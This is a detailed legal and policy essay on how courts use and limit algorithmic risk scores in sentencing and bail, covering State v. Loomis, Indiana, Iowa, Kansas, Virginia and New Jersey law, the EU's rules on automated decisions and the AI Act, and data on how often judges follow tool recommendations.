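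Bradley reasoned that using gender makes the scores more accurate, because a tool that ignored it would misclassify both men and women. The court also held that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on his gender. It is hard to see how he could have, since the law required clear and convincing evidence and he was not allowed to see the formula through which gender could have affected his sentence. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, a separate constitutional guarantee, so the court left open whether a risk score that uses gender would survive that challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court had relied on equal protection in 1976 to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite the statistics that Oklahoma offered in its defense.

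### What a judge may do with a score

Bradley listed three matters on which a COMPAS score may be a relevant factor:

- diverting low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison
- assessing whether an offender can live under supervision in the community safely and effectively
- setting the terms of probation and supervision, and the response to violations

She then limited how judges may use scores. A judge may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" when the judge decides whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. The judge must also explain which factors other than the score "independently support the sentence imposed".

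Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score has to state these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

- Northpointe has treated the tool as proprietary to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
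- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Bradley wanted officials to update the cautions as new research appeared, for example if Wisconsin completed its own validation study.

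The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a court that uses scores to choose who avoids prison is also, in effect, using them to choose who goes. Suppose two burglars have committed similar crimes and the judge is inclined to send both to prison. One scores 2 and the other 9. The judge may use the low score to divert the first burglar. If the second then goes to prison, the difference in their scores explains why only one did, even though the judge never counted the 9 against the second.

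The same problem comes up with community supervision. Bradley allowed judges to consider the score when assessing whether an offender would be safe on probation, but not to use it to determine whether the offender goes to prison. Yet safety on probation is a large part of that decision. Horne cited the score while "ruling out probation", which fits both the permitted use and the forbidden one.

The word "determine" can be read in two ways. Schimel and Remington took it to mean that a judge cannot send someone to prison because of a score alone, but also "cannot ignore the COMPAS score completely". On that reading, a score may make the difference in a close case, as long as the judge has other reasons too. On the stricter reading, a score may never make the difference between prison and probation. Bradley's wording gives the stricter reading some support, because she refers to "the determinative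 factor" only in the limit on judging the safety of supervision, as if the other two limits went further. But that reading is hard to reconcile with her approval of diversion. She never says which reading is right, and most of the hard cases depend on the answer.

After the ruling, the law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that it was one of the most sophisticated any court had produced on risk tools, but he doubted that judges could follow it. He said that, with everything else equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

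The cautions may not help much with this, because they are the same in every report and a judge cannot learn from them how far to trust a particular score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders, and then sees an 8 for a black defendant, does not know whether the right figure is 8, 7 or 5. Lowering the score because of the defendant's race would raise its own legal problems. The judge can treat all scores with a little more suspicion or carry on as before, and an appeals court would find it hard to tell which had happened.

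### Considering and relying

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that readers would misunderstand it. The court of appeals had asked whether judges may rely on COMPAS. Bradley had answered that they may consider it, but she sometimes used the two words interchangeably. Roggensack used a dictionary to distinguish considering a score, which means observing it and weighing it with everything else, from relying on it, which means depending on it. In her view, the Constitution allows judges to consider a score but not to rely on it.

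The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear in extreme cases. A judge who reads a 9 and imposes the maximum without looking further has relied on the score, while one who reads it and puts it aside has only considered it. But a factor that a judge weighs will sometimes decide the sentence. If the other evidence is evenly balanced and the score tips the judge towards prison, the sentence depends on the score, even though the judge did what Roggensack asked.

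In Loomis's own case, Schimel and Remington told the court that Horne "did rely on COMPAS at sentencing", and the court of appeals had described the sentence the same way. By Roggensack's definition of "rely", the state had admitted that the sentencing violated due process. Presumably its lawyers meant only that Horne had treated the score as one factor among several, and Roggensack herself thought he had only mentioned it in passing. Still, if the attorney general's office did not observe the distinction in a brief to the state's highest court, trial judges speaking from the bench probably won't either.

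Abrahamson wanted a rule that was easier to check, one requiring any judge who considers a risk score to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, its weaknesses and its relevance to the person being sentenced. She admitted that this would add work for busy courts, but thought that explaining a sentence was already part of a judge's job and that appeals courts needed something to review. The other justices did not adopt the requirement. A judge who had to explain why a score was useful in a particular case would at least have had to think about it, and the defendant could have answered the reasons given, though the requirement might well have produced a standard paragraph for judges to read aloud.

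### "Exactly the same" sentence

The court then had to decide whether Horne had broken the rule. When Horne denied the motion for a new hearing, he said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the attached COMPAS report. He had relied on the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's poor prospects under supervision, and had then turned to COMPAS, which "supported that evaluation". Bradley accepted this and concluded that Horne had essentially given COMPAS "little or no weight".

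There were reasons to be more skeptical of Horne's statement. He made it almost seventeen months after the sentencing, while ruling on a claim that he had acted unconstitutionally. At an earlier hearing on the same motion, according to the transcript Rosenberg quotes, he had said that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" using COMPAS. The presentence report warned against that use. Bradley cites the warning as proof that Horne knew the limits on the score, but she does not discuss his remark about training. Even the state, which was defending the sentence, had not been willing to say that the score mattered as little as the court found.

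Rosenberg argued that Wisconsin law did not let a judge settle the question in this way. In *State v. Travis* (2013), the same court had considered the case of a judge who wrongly believed that a mandatory minimum sentence applied. It held that a judge's later denial of having relied on wrong information does not settle whether the judge relied on it, and that other good grounds for the sentence don't cure the error. But *Travis* concerned false information, which a judge may not use at all, and Loomis had not shown that his score was false. Once the court had decided that judges may consider scores, he needed to show that the score had determined the outcome, not just that Horne had used it.

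It is very hard to show that a score decided a sentence. A judge might send 100 people with high scores to prison, 15 of whom would have received probation if the judge had not seen the scores. All 100 have committed a crime, and nearly all have a record, so the judge can give respectable reasons in each case. If asked afterwards whether each sentence would have been the same without the score, the judge might sincerely say yes every time and be wrong about 15. An appeals court reading the transcripts could not pick out those 15. The jump in Virginia sentences that Stevenson and Doleac found at the low-risk cut-off could be made up of cases like these, each with an adequate explanation.

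A defendant could still win if the judge gave no reason but the score, or admitted that the score had changed the sentence. But a careful judge will give other reasons, and a judge who knows the rule has little incentive to make that admission. A judge could provide better evidence of the score's effect by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, which an appeals court could then compare with the final sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not ask for this.

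The duty to give independent reasons is also less demanding than it looks, because the reasons are often not independent of the score. Horne cited Loomis's criminal history and his failures on supervision. The COMPAS report recorded 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. According to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history. When a judge concludes from a long record that a defendant is high-risk, and then sees a high score calculated mostly from that record, the score adds little new evidence but may still make the judge more confident.

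If a score may only corroborate a judge's decision, it is unclear why a court should want one. Horne said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but he did not say what he would have done if Loomis had scored 2. If a 2 might have persuaded him to grant probation, the score could have affected the outcome, and a 2 would have been the useful result. If no score could have changed his mind, reading it gave him only a scientific-sounding reason to offer Loomis. Cynics say that judges decide first and then cite the risk score because it agrees with them. In this case, the state's best evidence that the sentence was lawful was that Horne had done so.

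An earlier Wisconsin case suggests that low scores do not bind judges. In *State v. Samsa* (2015), the defendant wanted the judge to follow COMPAS, which had rated him low-risk. The trial judge declined, and took the report's section on his treatment needs as a sign that he was dangerous. The court of appeals upheld the sentence. It called COMPAS "merely one tool" and said a judge may rely on some parts of an assessment and reject others. Bradley quotes this with approval. Both rulings protect the judge's discretion, as intended, but together they let a judge put aside a favorable score and cite an unfavorable one, and neither Samsa nor Loomis had a remedy.

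### In the court's defense

Horne's statement was at least very plausible. He believed that Loomis, a repeat offender, had driven the car in a shooting that could have killed someone. According to Schimel and Remington, Horne also discussed Loomis's chaotic upbringing, patchy work history, drug addiction, past sex offending and refusal to accept responsibility, as well as his girlfriend's view that he was a good father. Few judges who believed those facts would have granted probation, whatever the COMPAS chart showed, and Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The unproven shooting probably counted against Loomis far more than the score did.

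It is also hard to know what influenced a judge when no algorithm is involved. Appeals courts cannot tell how much a victim's tears, a prosecutor's recommendation or the defendant's manner affected a sentence, and they do not order a new hearing every time a judge mentions one of them. They ask whether the judge considered proper factors and explained the result. Bradley applied the same test to a new kind of information. A stricter test for scores alone would have given judges a reason to read them without mentioning them, which would be worse for defendants than an open reference.

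Banning the scores would have had drawbacks too. Bradley worried about judges who decide on intuition, and quoted an earlier warning from her court about conclusions that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". A low score can also give a nervous judge grounds for keeping someone out of prison. If judges without a mediocre score would rely on worse predictions that they never write down, admitting the score with warnings is a reasonable compromise.

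Loomis was an easy case because the other evidence pointed so strongly towards prison, but that evidence supports the result more than the court's test. The rule matters most to defendants who had a real possibility of probation. In their cases, a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is less plausible and just as hard to disprove.

Loomis did win a correction on another point. At the same hearing, Horne had sentenced him in a separate case over the sale of prescription pills, wrongly believing that the sale had led to someone's death. The state conceded the mistake, and Horne changed that sentence. The claim about the death could be checked against the facts, but nobody could make a comparable check on the score's influence.

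### Paul Zilly's six months

Angwin and colleagues describe another Wisconsin case, in which the judge said the score had made a difference. Paul Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker with a methamphetamine habit, stole a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS had rated Zilly a high risk for violence and a medium risk for reoffending in general. At the sentencing hearing in February 2013, where Zilly first learned of his scores, Judge James Babler said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

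Zilly appealed, and his public defender called Tim Brennan, the creator of COMPAS, to testify. Brennan said he had not designed it for sentencing but had gradually become more open to courts using it. He still did not like the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would likely have given "one year, six months".

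By Judge Babler's estimate, the score added six months, or a third, to the term he would otherwise have chosen. That explains only part of the gap between the plea deal and the original sentence, since Babler thought he would have exceeded the recommended year anyway. Like Horne, he was reconstructing his reasoning after the fact. Nine months had passed, and he had since heard the tool's creator express doubts about it. His account may be no more accurate than Horne's, but it is somewhat easier to believe because it went against his own earlier decision.

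Babler made his admission more than two years before the *Loomis* ruling. Under that ruling, it would be strong evidence that he had used a score to determine the severity of a sentence. If he had instead said that Zilly's drug use and the thefts justified two years and that COMPAS merely confirmed this, an appeals court would have had little reason to intervene. Zilly would then have served six more months because his judge was less candid or less aware of what had influenced him.

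### After the ruling

Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court's docket shows that in March 2017 the justices invited the acting solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court, to give the government's views, which suggested they might take the case. The government filed its brief in May. On June 26 the justices declined to hear the case in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017), a one-line order that gave no reasons. Such a refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the court below. Bradley's rule stayed in force in Wisconsin but did not become binding anywhere else. Other states have set their own rules, as Indiana had already done in *Malenchik v. State* (2010).

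Wisconsin had stopped putting the scores in presentence reports while the state supreme court considered the case. In January 2017, six months after the ruling, the columnist Bruce Murphy asked the corrections department about its use of COMPAS (*State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test*, 2017). A spokesman replied that such assessments could serve many purposes and listed presentence investigations first. He did not answer Murphy's main question, whether the department was concerned about racial bias.

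A Wisconsin defendant who thinks a score led to a harsher sentence has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge used it improperly. The defendant's motion normally goes first to the trial court. Loomis's went to Judge Horne and Zilly's to Judge Babler, so in both cases the judge who had imposed the sentence also ruled on the score's influence.

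## Other rules that keep the decision with a judge

Wisconsin requires a judge who uses a score to have other support for the sentence, but it does not require anything of a judge who ignores one. Other laws put more pressure on judges by requiring them to consider the score, setting a default action that holds unless the judge decides otherwise, or requiring written reasons for a departure. The judge still decides under all of these laws, but they differ in how much work it takes to disagree with the tool and whether a higher court can review the result.

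| State and decision | What the judge must do | Reasons for departing | Reasons for following | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, sentencing | May consider the score | None specific to the score | None specific to the score | Appeals courts, which leave its weight to the trial judge |
| Kansas, type of probation | Needs at least a moderate score to order community corrections | Cannot depart if the score is low | None specific to the score | Appeals courts, on whether the defendant could check the score |
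| Virginia, sentencing | Must consider the guidelines | Written, for leaving the recommended range | None | No appeal; a state commission collects the explanations |
| New Jersey, bail | Must consider the score and recommendation | Written | Written, if the judge orders detention | Appeals courts, for abuse of discretion |

### A score as information in Indiana

Six years before *Loomis*, Anthony Malenchik challenged an Indiana judge's use of two scores at his sentencing. One came from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) and the other from the SASSI, a questionnaire that screens for drug and alcohol dependence. Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender, and the judge gave him six years with two suspended. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), he complained that the judge had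 counted the scores as an aggravating circumstance, a fact that justifies a harsher sentence.

Justice Dickson agreed that a score is not an aggravating circumstance. His opinion, extracted in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Malenchik v. State* (2010), points out that a probation officer who fills in the LSI-R has to judge matters such as the offender's attitudes, friends and family life. A trial judge who hears the evidence might judge them differently. The LSI-R manual also warns that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

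But sentences in Indiana are also meant to reform people, and Dickson thought the research behind the tools was strong for that purpose. He cited a study of 13,221 offenders which concluded that low-risk people should generally stay out of residential programs. A judge can't act on that advice without some estimate of who is low-risk. Dickson therefore wrote that judges "may, and if possible should" take scores into account, and he rejected a lower court's view that scoring models undercut individual sentencing. He answered the complaint that the scores repeat other evidence by saying that presentence reports are also full of repetition and nobody objects to them for that.

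Under the resulting rule, a score may not determine the "gross length" of a sentence but may help determine how the person serves it, including how much of it the judge suspends. This rule is easier to state than Wisconsin's, but it protects defendants less than it seems to. Malenchik's sentence of six years with two suspended meant up to four years in prison. If the judge had suspended four years, he would have faced up to two. The gross length is six years either way, so a score could double a person's time in prison without breaking the rule. Dickson left the weight of the scores to trial judges' discretion, which gives an appeals court little to correct.

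### Time and access to challenge a score

In Iowa, Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his ex-girlfriend's apartment door. The prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence with probation, but the judge sent him to prison for up to ten years. His presentence report had one sentence about a risk tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, which said the result indicated supervision "at an intensive level". A lower appeals court threw out the prison sentence because no Iowa statute authorized judges to use the tool at sentencing.

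The Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018). Guise had not raised the legislative-authority argument, and he had not objected to the score at his sentencing, so the justices declined to decide whether its use violated due process. *Guise* neither approves nor forbids risk scores, though people sometimes cite it alongside *Loomis* and *Malenchik* as a ruling on them.

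Justice Appel wrote a separate opinion, which no other justice joined. He noted that defendants usually get the presentence report only a few days before sentencing. That is enough time to remind the judge of a tool's limits but not to seriously challenge its reliability, which would probably require an expert. A poor defendant needs the court's approval before hiring one, the state will want its own expert in reply, and the hearing may be delayed several weeks. A jailed defendant who hopes for probation would have to spend those weeks in jail to dispute the score. Appel also asked whether the tool counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Iowa judges may not hold such arrests against a defendant directly, and he did not see why they should "come in the back door" through a score. He concluded that a judge should not use a score unless the defendant has had an adequate opportunity to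 challenge it.

Defendants sometimes want the judge to consider the assessment. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the defendant argued that the judge had failed to recognize the court's discretion to consider the risk information in his presentence report. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld his convictions but ordered a new sentencing.

Kansas has gone further on defendants' access to their assessments. John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which the guidelines called for probation. His high-risk LSI-R result allowed the judge to place him under community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision. Walls thought the result was wrong, because his record contained only nonviolent misdemeanors and he had no drug or alcohol problem. When his lawyer asked to see the assessment, the court provided only the cover page. The judge reasoned that the law gave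 the defense access to "diagnostic" reports, and that the assessment was not one because only a medical provider can diagnose.

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence. It held that the assessment was part of the presentence report and that withholding it also violated due process, because a defendant can't correct answers he hasn't seen. Walls was entitled to the questions, his answers and the points for each. Loomis, by contrast, saw his answers about his record but never learned how much each one counted. The Kansas court's order excluded proprietary material, which nobody had requested. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

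The Kansas statute behind the case also gives a score more legal force than Wisconsin or Indiana would allow. A judge may order community corrections only for people whom the tool rates as moderate risk or higher. The judge may still choose ordinary supervision for someone with a high score, but has no discretion to order community corrections for someone with a low one, even with excellent reasons to think the tool is wrong. This loss of discretion is tolerable mainly because less is at stake than in a decision about prison, and because the rule restrains the state and not the defendant.

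### Virginia's explanations

Virginia law requires a judge to "review and consider the suitability" of the sentencing guidelines (Virginia General Assembly, *Discretionary sentencing guidelines; written explanation, appeal*, 2023). The judge must file a written explanation only if the sentence falls outside the recommended range.

No appeals court will enforce the duty, because under the Code of Virginia's *§ 19.2-298.01*, a judge's failure to follow any part of the guidelines statute "shall not be reviewable on appeal" and can't support any other challenge to the sentence. In an opinion published by Virginia Courts, a defendant named Hash argued that the trial judge should have reduced his guidelines range because Hash had accepted responsibility. Virginia's Court of Appeals answered that the statute "squarely foreclosed" the argument. In another opinion, on FindLaw, the court explained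 that a sentence within the legislature's maximum is not an abuse of discretion.

The explanations go instead to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, which can use them to learn where judges think the guidelines are wrong but can't change anyone's sentence. Thomas (2022) reports in *The Calamity of Sentencing* that judges gave no reason for about 15 percent of upward departures from 2012 to 2016, and considers this a violation of due process. Judges did give a reason for the other 85 percent or so, even though they faced no threat of reversal. This suggests that habit alone can make a reporting duty work tolerably well, although these figures don't measure how good the reasons were.

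A 2023 Virginia bill would have required adequate explanations for sentences and let defendants appeal if an explanation was inadequate. It died in a House of Delegates committee, according to LegiScan's *VA SB939* (2023).

The duty to explain may not cover the risk tool's advice, because it applies when a judge leaves the recommended range of punishment. Suppose the guidelines recommend seven to twelve months in jail for a thief and the risk tool recommends an alternative to jail. A judge who imposes nine months has rejected the tool's advice but stayed within the range, and so arguably has no departure to explain. The written reasons would look the same whether a judge ignored the tool in every such case or followed it in every case.

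A Virginia statute on artificial intelligence, in force since July 2025, reserves decisions about pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole for the judge or other responsible official, and forbids anyone to make them without a human decision-maker. Recommendations from AI-based tools remain open to any challenge the law otherwise permits. The statute does not require the decision-maker to say what part the tool played. It is also not obvious that a worksheet of points that can be added up by hand counts as artificial intelligence.

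### New Jersey's written reasons

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014), the bail reform law that took effect in 2017, requires a judge to consider the risk assessment and its recommendation before making any release decision. That decision is normally due within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. A judge who releases the defendant on terms that contradict the recommendation must explain why in the release document.

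Every detention order must contain written findings and reasons, whatever the tool recommended. A judge who follows a recommendation to detain must therefore write at least as much as one who detains against the tool's advice. Only a judge who releases a defendant as recommended can do so without written reasons. That is the right exception if jailing someone needlessly is a worse mistake than releasing someone who should have been detained. But no one can tell from the paperwork whether the judge thought about those releases or just signed them.

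Judges can't detain anyone on the tool's advice alone. The prosecutor must first request detention, and a hearing follows where the defendant has a lawyer and the state ordinarily must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. In 2017 prosecutors requested detention in 19,366 of 44,319 cases. They withdrew some requests and courts dismissed others, and judges granted 57 percent of the 14,016 that reached a hearing. These totals don't include what the tool had recommended.

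Either side can ask a higher court to review the decision for abuse of discretion. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge had departed from a recommendation of detention without explaining why in writing, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for the judge to do so. This remedy is mild and has the same weakness as Judge Horne's statement in *Loomis*, because a judge who writes reasons after an appeal has begun will naturally defend the decision.

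A second appeal from 2017, published by New Jersey Courts, shows why a judge's reasons matter. The trial judge gave weight to the defendant's low scores but did not explain why the recommendation of detention was wrong. The appeals court noticed that neither score accounted for the several years the defendant had spent confined in a juvenile facility. Someone in custody has little opportunity to miss a court date or be arrested on the street, so a clean recent record meant less than usual. A release order without reasons would not have prompted the judge to consider this gap in the scores.

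Review can also catch mistakes in the tool's inputs. Jonathan Mercedes was charged over a road-rage shooting, and later with drug offenses after police found 349 bags of heroin in a car he was driving. The pretrial reports in both cases recommended against release. The trial judge "look[ed] behind the numbers" and saw that the second report treated the shooting as a pending charge, even though police had not yet arrested Mercedes for it at the time of the drug offense. The judge thought that without that factor, the tool would have recommended release.

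In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the judge that the shooting did not count as a pending charge, but it found errors in his reasoning. He had treated two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant that should have been raised in a later motion. The court ordered him to reconsider, and Mercedes stayed in jail in the meantime. The court could confirm the error the judge had caught and identify the ones he had made only because he had explained his decision.

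### How a charge became evidence

The same ruling dealt with Hassan Travis, whom police had charged with armed robbery. Travis had no convictions or missed court dates, and he received the lowest possible score on both scales. The report still recommended against release. New Jersey's Decision Making Framework, which converts scores into recommendations, required that result for anyone charged with first-degree robbery, whatever their score.

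A court rule made the recommendation more than advice, because it allowed judges to treat a recommendation against release as sufficient evidence for detention. Travis's robbery charge produced such a recommendation, which then served as the evidence that justified jailing him, and his risk score had no influence. The legislature had created a presumption of detention only for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. A committee advising the court had wanted a longer list, partly to save court time. It could not amend the statute, so a majority proposed the rule instead.

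Chief Justice Rabner's opinion held that, except in the two categories in the statute, a recommendation based only on the type of charge can't justify detention by itself. The judge has to look at the rest of the evidence. By then Travis had pleaded guilty and no longer needed the ruling, but other jailed defendants could ask for new hearings if judges had relied solely on such a recommendation to detain them.

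Four years later the legislature revived the old approach for certain gun crimes. In *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive to the state's courts, Grant (2022) explains that pretrial staff must now recommend against release in these cases. If there is probable cause for the charge, judges may treat that recommendation as enough to overcome the presumption of release. Under the amended court rule, such a recommendation may again be "sufficient evidence" for detention, a phrase that Rabner's court had removed in 2018. Grant insists that this is not a presumption of detention and that the state must still prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. It is hard to see what the state has left to prove if the recommendation can be sufficient, although the judge can still find it insufficient.

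The direction of a default matters as much as its strength. Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, whereas New Jersey's gun provision favors jail regardless of the score. A judge who follows the New Jersey provision defers to the legislature's view of gun crime. The statute calls the result a recommendation "obtained using a risk assessment instrument", which misleadingly makes that policy look scientific.

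The New Jersey Judiciary reports for the 2026–27 budget year that its courts still use the same tool and framework, and that the legislature has amended the law several times. In January 2026, New Jersey Courts' *Directive #01-26* (2026) barred staff from using reviews of people already on release to move a defendant from the lowest level of monitoring to release on recognizance. This makes the level set at the start a little harder to lower.

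### The European test of real human involvement

American courts mostly examine what a judge considered and wrote down, whereas the test in European data protection law is whether a person actually made the decision or only approved the result of an automated process.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers personal data that authorities handle in criminal matters, including in criminal courts. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state may authorize exceptions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The article also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as race, religion or health.

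The rule's reach depends on the word "solely". If any signature were enough, an agency could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". In guidelines on the similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most data processing outside criminal justice, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A judge has both by law, so the harder case is a judge who could change the decision but in practice never does.

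In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but kept the factors and weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was insufficient. The EU Court feared that otherwise nobody would be accountable for the decision, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA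 could say the decision wasn't its own.

Pretrial agencies and makers of risk tools defend themselves much as SCHUFA did, by saying that someone else makes the decision. If the court's reasoning in SCHUFA's case applied to bail, and judges jailed nearly everyone whom a tool flagged, the law might treat the agency that calculated the scores as the decision-maker. The agency would then need its own legal authority and safeguards, even though a judge formally decides.

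But the analogy is limited. The ruling interprets the GDPR, not Article 11, and a judge, unlike a bank clerk, hears both sides in public. The Court's test also has the same problem as agreement rates, because banks that refuse nearly everyone with a low score may be deferring to SCHUFA or may have their own reasons for refusing people with low incomes and unpaid bills. Enforcement would be awkward too. The directive bars data protection authorities from supervising courts when they act as courts, so the question would be left mainly to other judges.

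The EU's AI Act regulates the tools themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective facts linked to the crime. Tools that estimate reoffending for law enforcement authorities without relying solely on profiling or personality traits are "high-risk", meaning lawful but heavily regulated. So are tools that help a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A bail or sentencing score could fall into either high-risk group, depending on who runs the tool and for whom. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

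Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, though critics such as Ben Green doubt that people can do what such rules expect of them. The Act also entitles a person harmed by a decision based on the system's output to an explanation of the system's role in it. This right could therefore apply when a judge follows the output, which Virginia's rules don't require the judge to explain, but not when a judge rejects it.

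Many American-style tools might fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Statisticians derived the weights in the Public Safety Assessment from data, but the software only adds up nine published items, so a lawyer could argue either that the Act covers it or that it doesn't. It would be odd if a court could avoid the oversight rules by choosing a simpler tool, since a judge can defer to a checklist as easily as to a neural network.

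The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in courts and law enforcement are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, amendments adopted this year postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave the EU more time. Until December 2027, a European court that uses a lawful risk tool must satisfy Article 11 and national law, but not the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

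## How often judges depart from recommendations

A judge could approve every recommendation and still obey almost all of these laws. Researchers check whether judges do this by counting departures or reporting the agreement rate, which ranges from under a third of cases to nearly all.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose a tool recommends release in 80 percent of cases, and a judge who never looks at it releases 75 percent of defendants. The judge's decisions will match the recommendations by chance in 65 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25), even though the judge never defers to the tool.

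A second judge also ignores the tool but reads the criminal record. This judge releases 85 percent of the people the tool would release and 35 percent of the rest. The overall release rate is still 75 percent, but the judge agrees with the tool in 81 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.65).

The first judge releases 75 percent of defendants whatever the tool recommends, while the second releases 85 percent under one recommendation and 35 percent under the other. A gap like that shows that the decisions and the recommendations are connected, but not how, because a judge who relied on the tool could produce the same gap.

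### New York City

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares judges' decisions from 2021 to 2023 with the recommendations of the city's own tool, using the Data Collaborative for Justice's data on 251,917 arraignments. The tool predicts whether a defendant will attend every court date. It gives a score from 0 to 25, where higher scores mean attendance is more likely, and one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (ROR), "consider all options", or no ROR. The judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer all receive the result before the hearing.

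Goh and colleagues counted a decision as aligned if the judge released the defendant on recognizance when the tool recommended it, or imposed anything stricter when the tool recommended against it. They could not score the tool's middle category, which covers about 4 percent of cases, because any decision is consistent with it.

When the tool recommended release on recognizance (ROR), judges granted it in 30 percent of violent felony cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 83 percent of misdemeanor cases. When the tool recommended against ROR, they granted it in 4, 11 and 25 percent of cases, respectively. Judges who read the rap sheet but never opened the assessment would presumably also have produced a gap between the two groups, and Goh and colleagues state that their data can't show whether judges looked at the tool at all.

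The low rate of release on recognizance (ROR) for violent felonies is more useful evidence, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges simply ratify recommendations. Even when the defendant had a perfect score of 25, judges granted ROR in only 39 percent of violent felony cases, compared with 95 percent of misdemeanor cases. At scores of 19 to 22, which also bring a recommendation of ROR, judges granted it in 17 percent of violent felony cases.

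Part of the difference between charges comes from the law. New York's bail reform left nearly all violent felonies eligible for bail but fewer lesser charges, so judges have fewer ways to depart in minor cases. In borderline cases, the tool also requires more points to recommend ROR on a violent felony than on a misdemeanor. Judges who depart because the charge is violent therefore add a second penalty to the one already in the recommendation.

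Judges' reluctance to release defendants charged with violent felonies is odd if the aim is to get people back to court, because these defendants return more often than others do. In the most extreme example, judges followed 11 percent of recommendations for release on recognizance (ROR) on violent felony charges involving firearms or other weapons, compared with 48 percent for assault, although earlier research by the Data Collaborative for Justice had linked felony weapons charges to better attendance. Judges may well have been thinking about danger, which New York law doesn't let them use as a ground for bail, or about the statutory requirement to consider a history of gun use.

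Some departures led to supervised release rather than jail. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release on their own recognizance, judges ordered supervised release for 29 percent and bail or remand for 41 percent.

Judges also changed how often they followed the tool's recommendations, though the tool itself stayed much the same. In early 2020, soon after the city introduced the current version, judges followed 44 percent of ROR recommendations in violent felony cases. They followed 33 percent in the last quarter of that year and 30 percent in 2023. The early drop is hard to interpret because the pandemic changed which cases reached court. From 2021 to 2023, the rate for violent felonies fell from 38 to 27 percent in Queens and rose from 26 to 35 percent on Staten Island. A change in the mix of cases probably doesn't explain the decline in Queens.

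### Other American courts

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, reports how often individual judges, rather than courts, followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time, and the remaining 63 percent fell in between. These rates cover only release recommendations, so they can't be compared directly with an overall agreement rate such as the 65 percent in the example.

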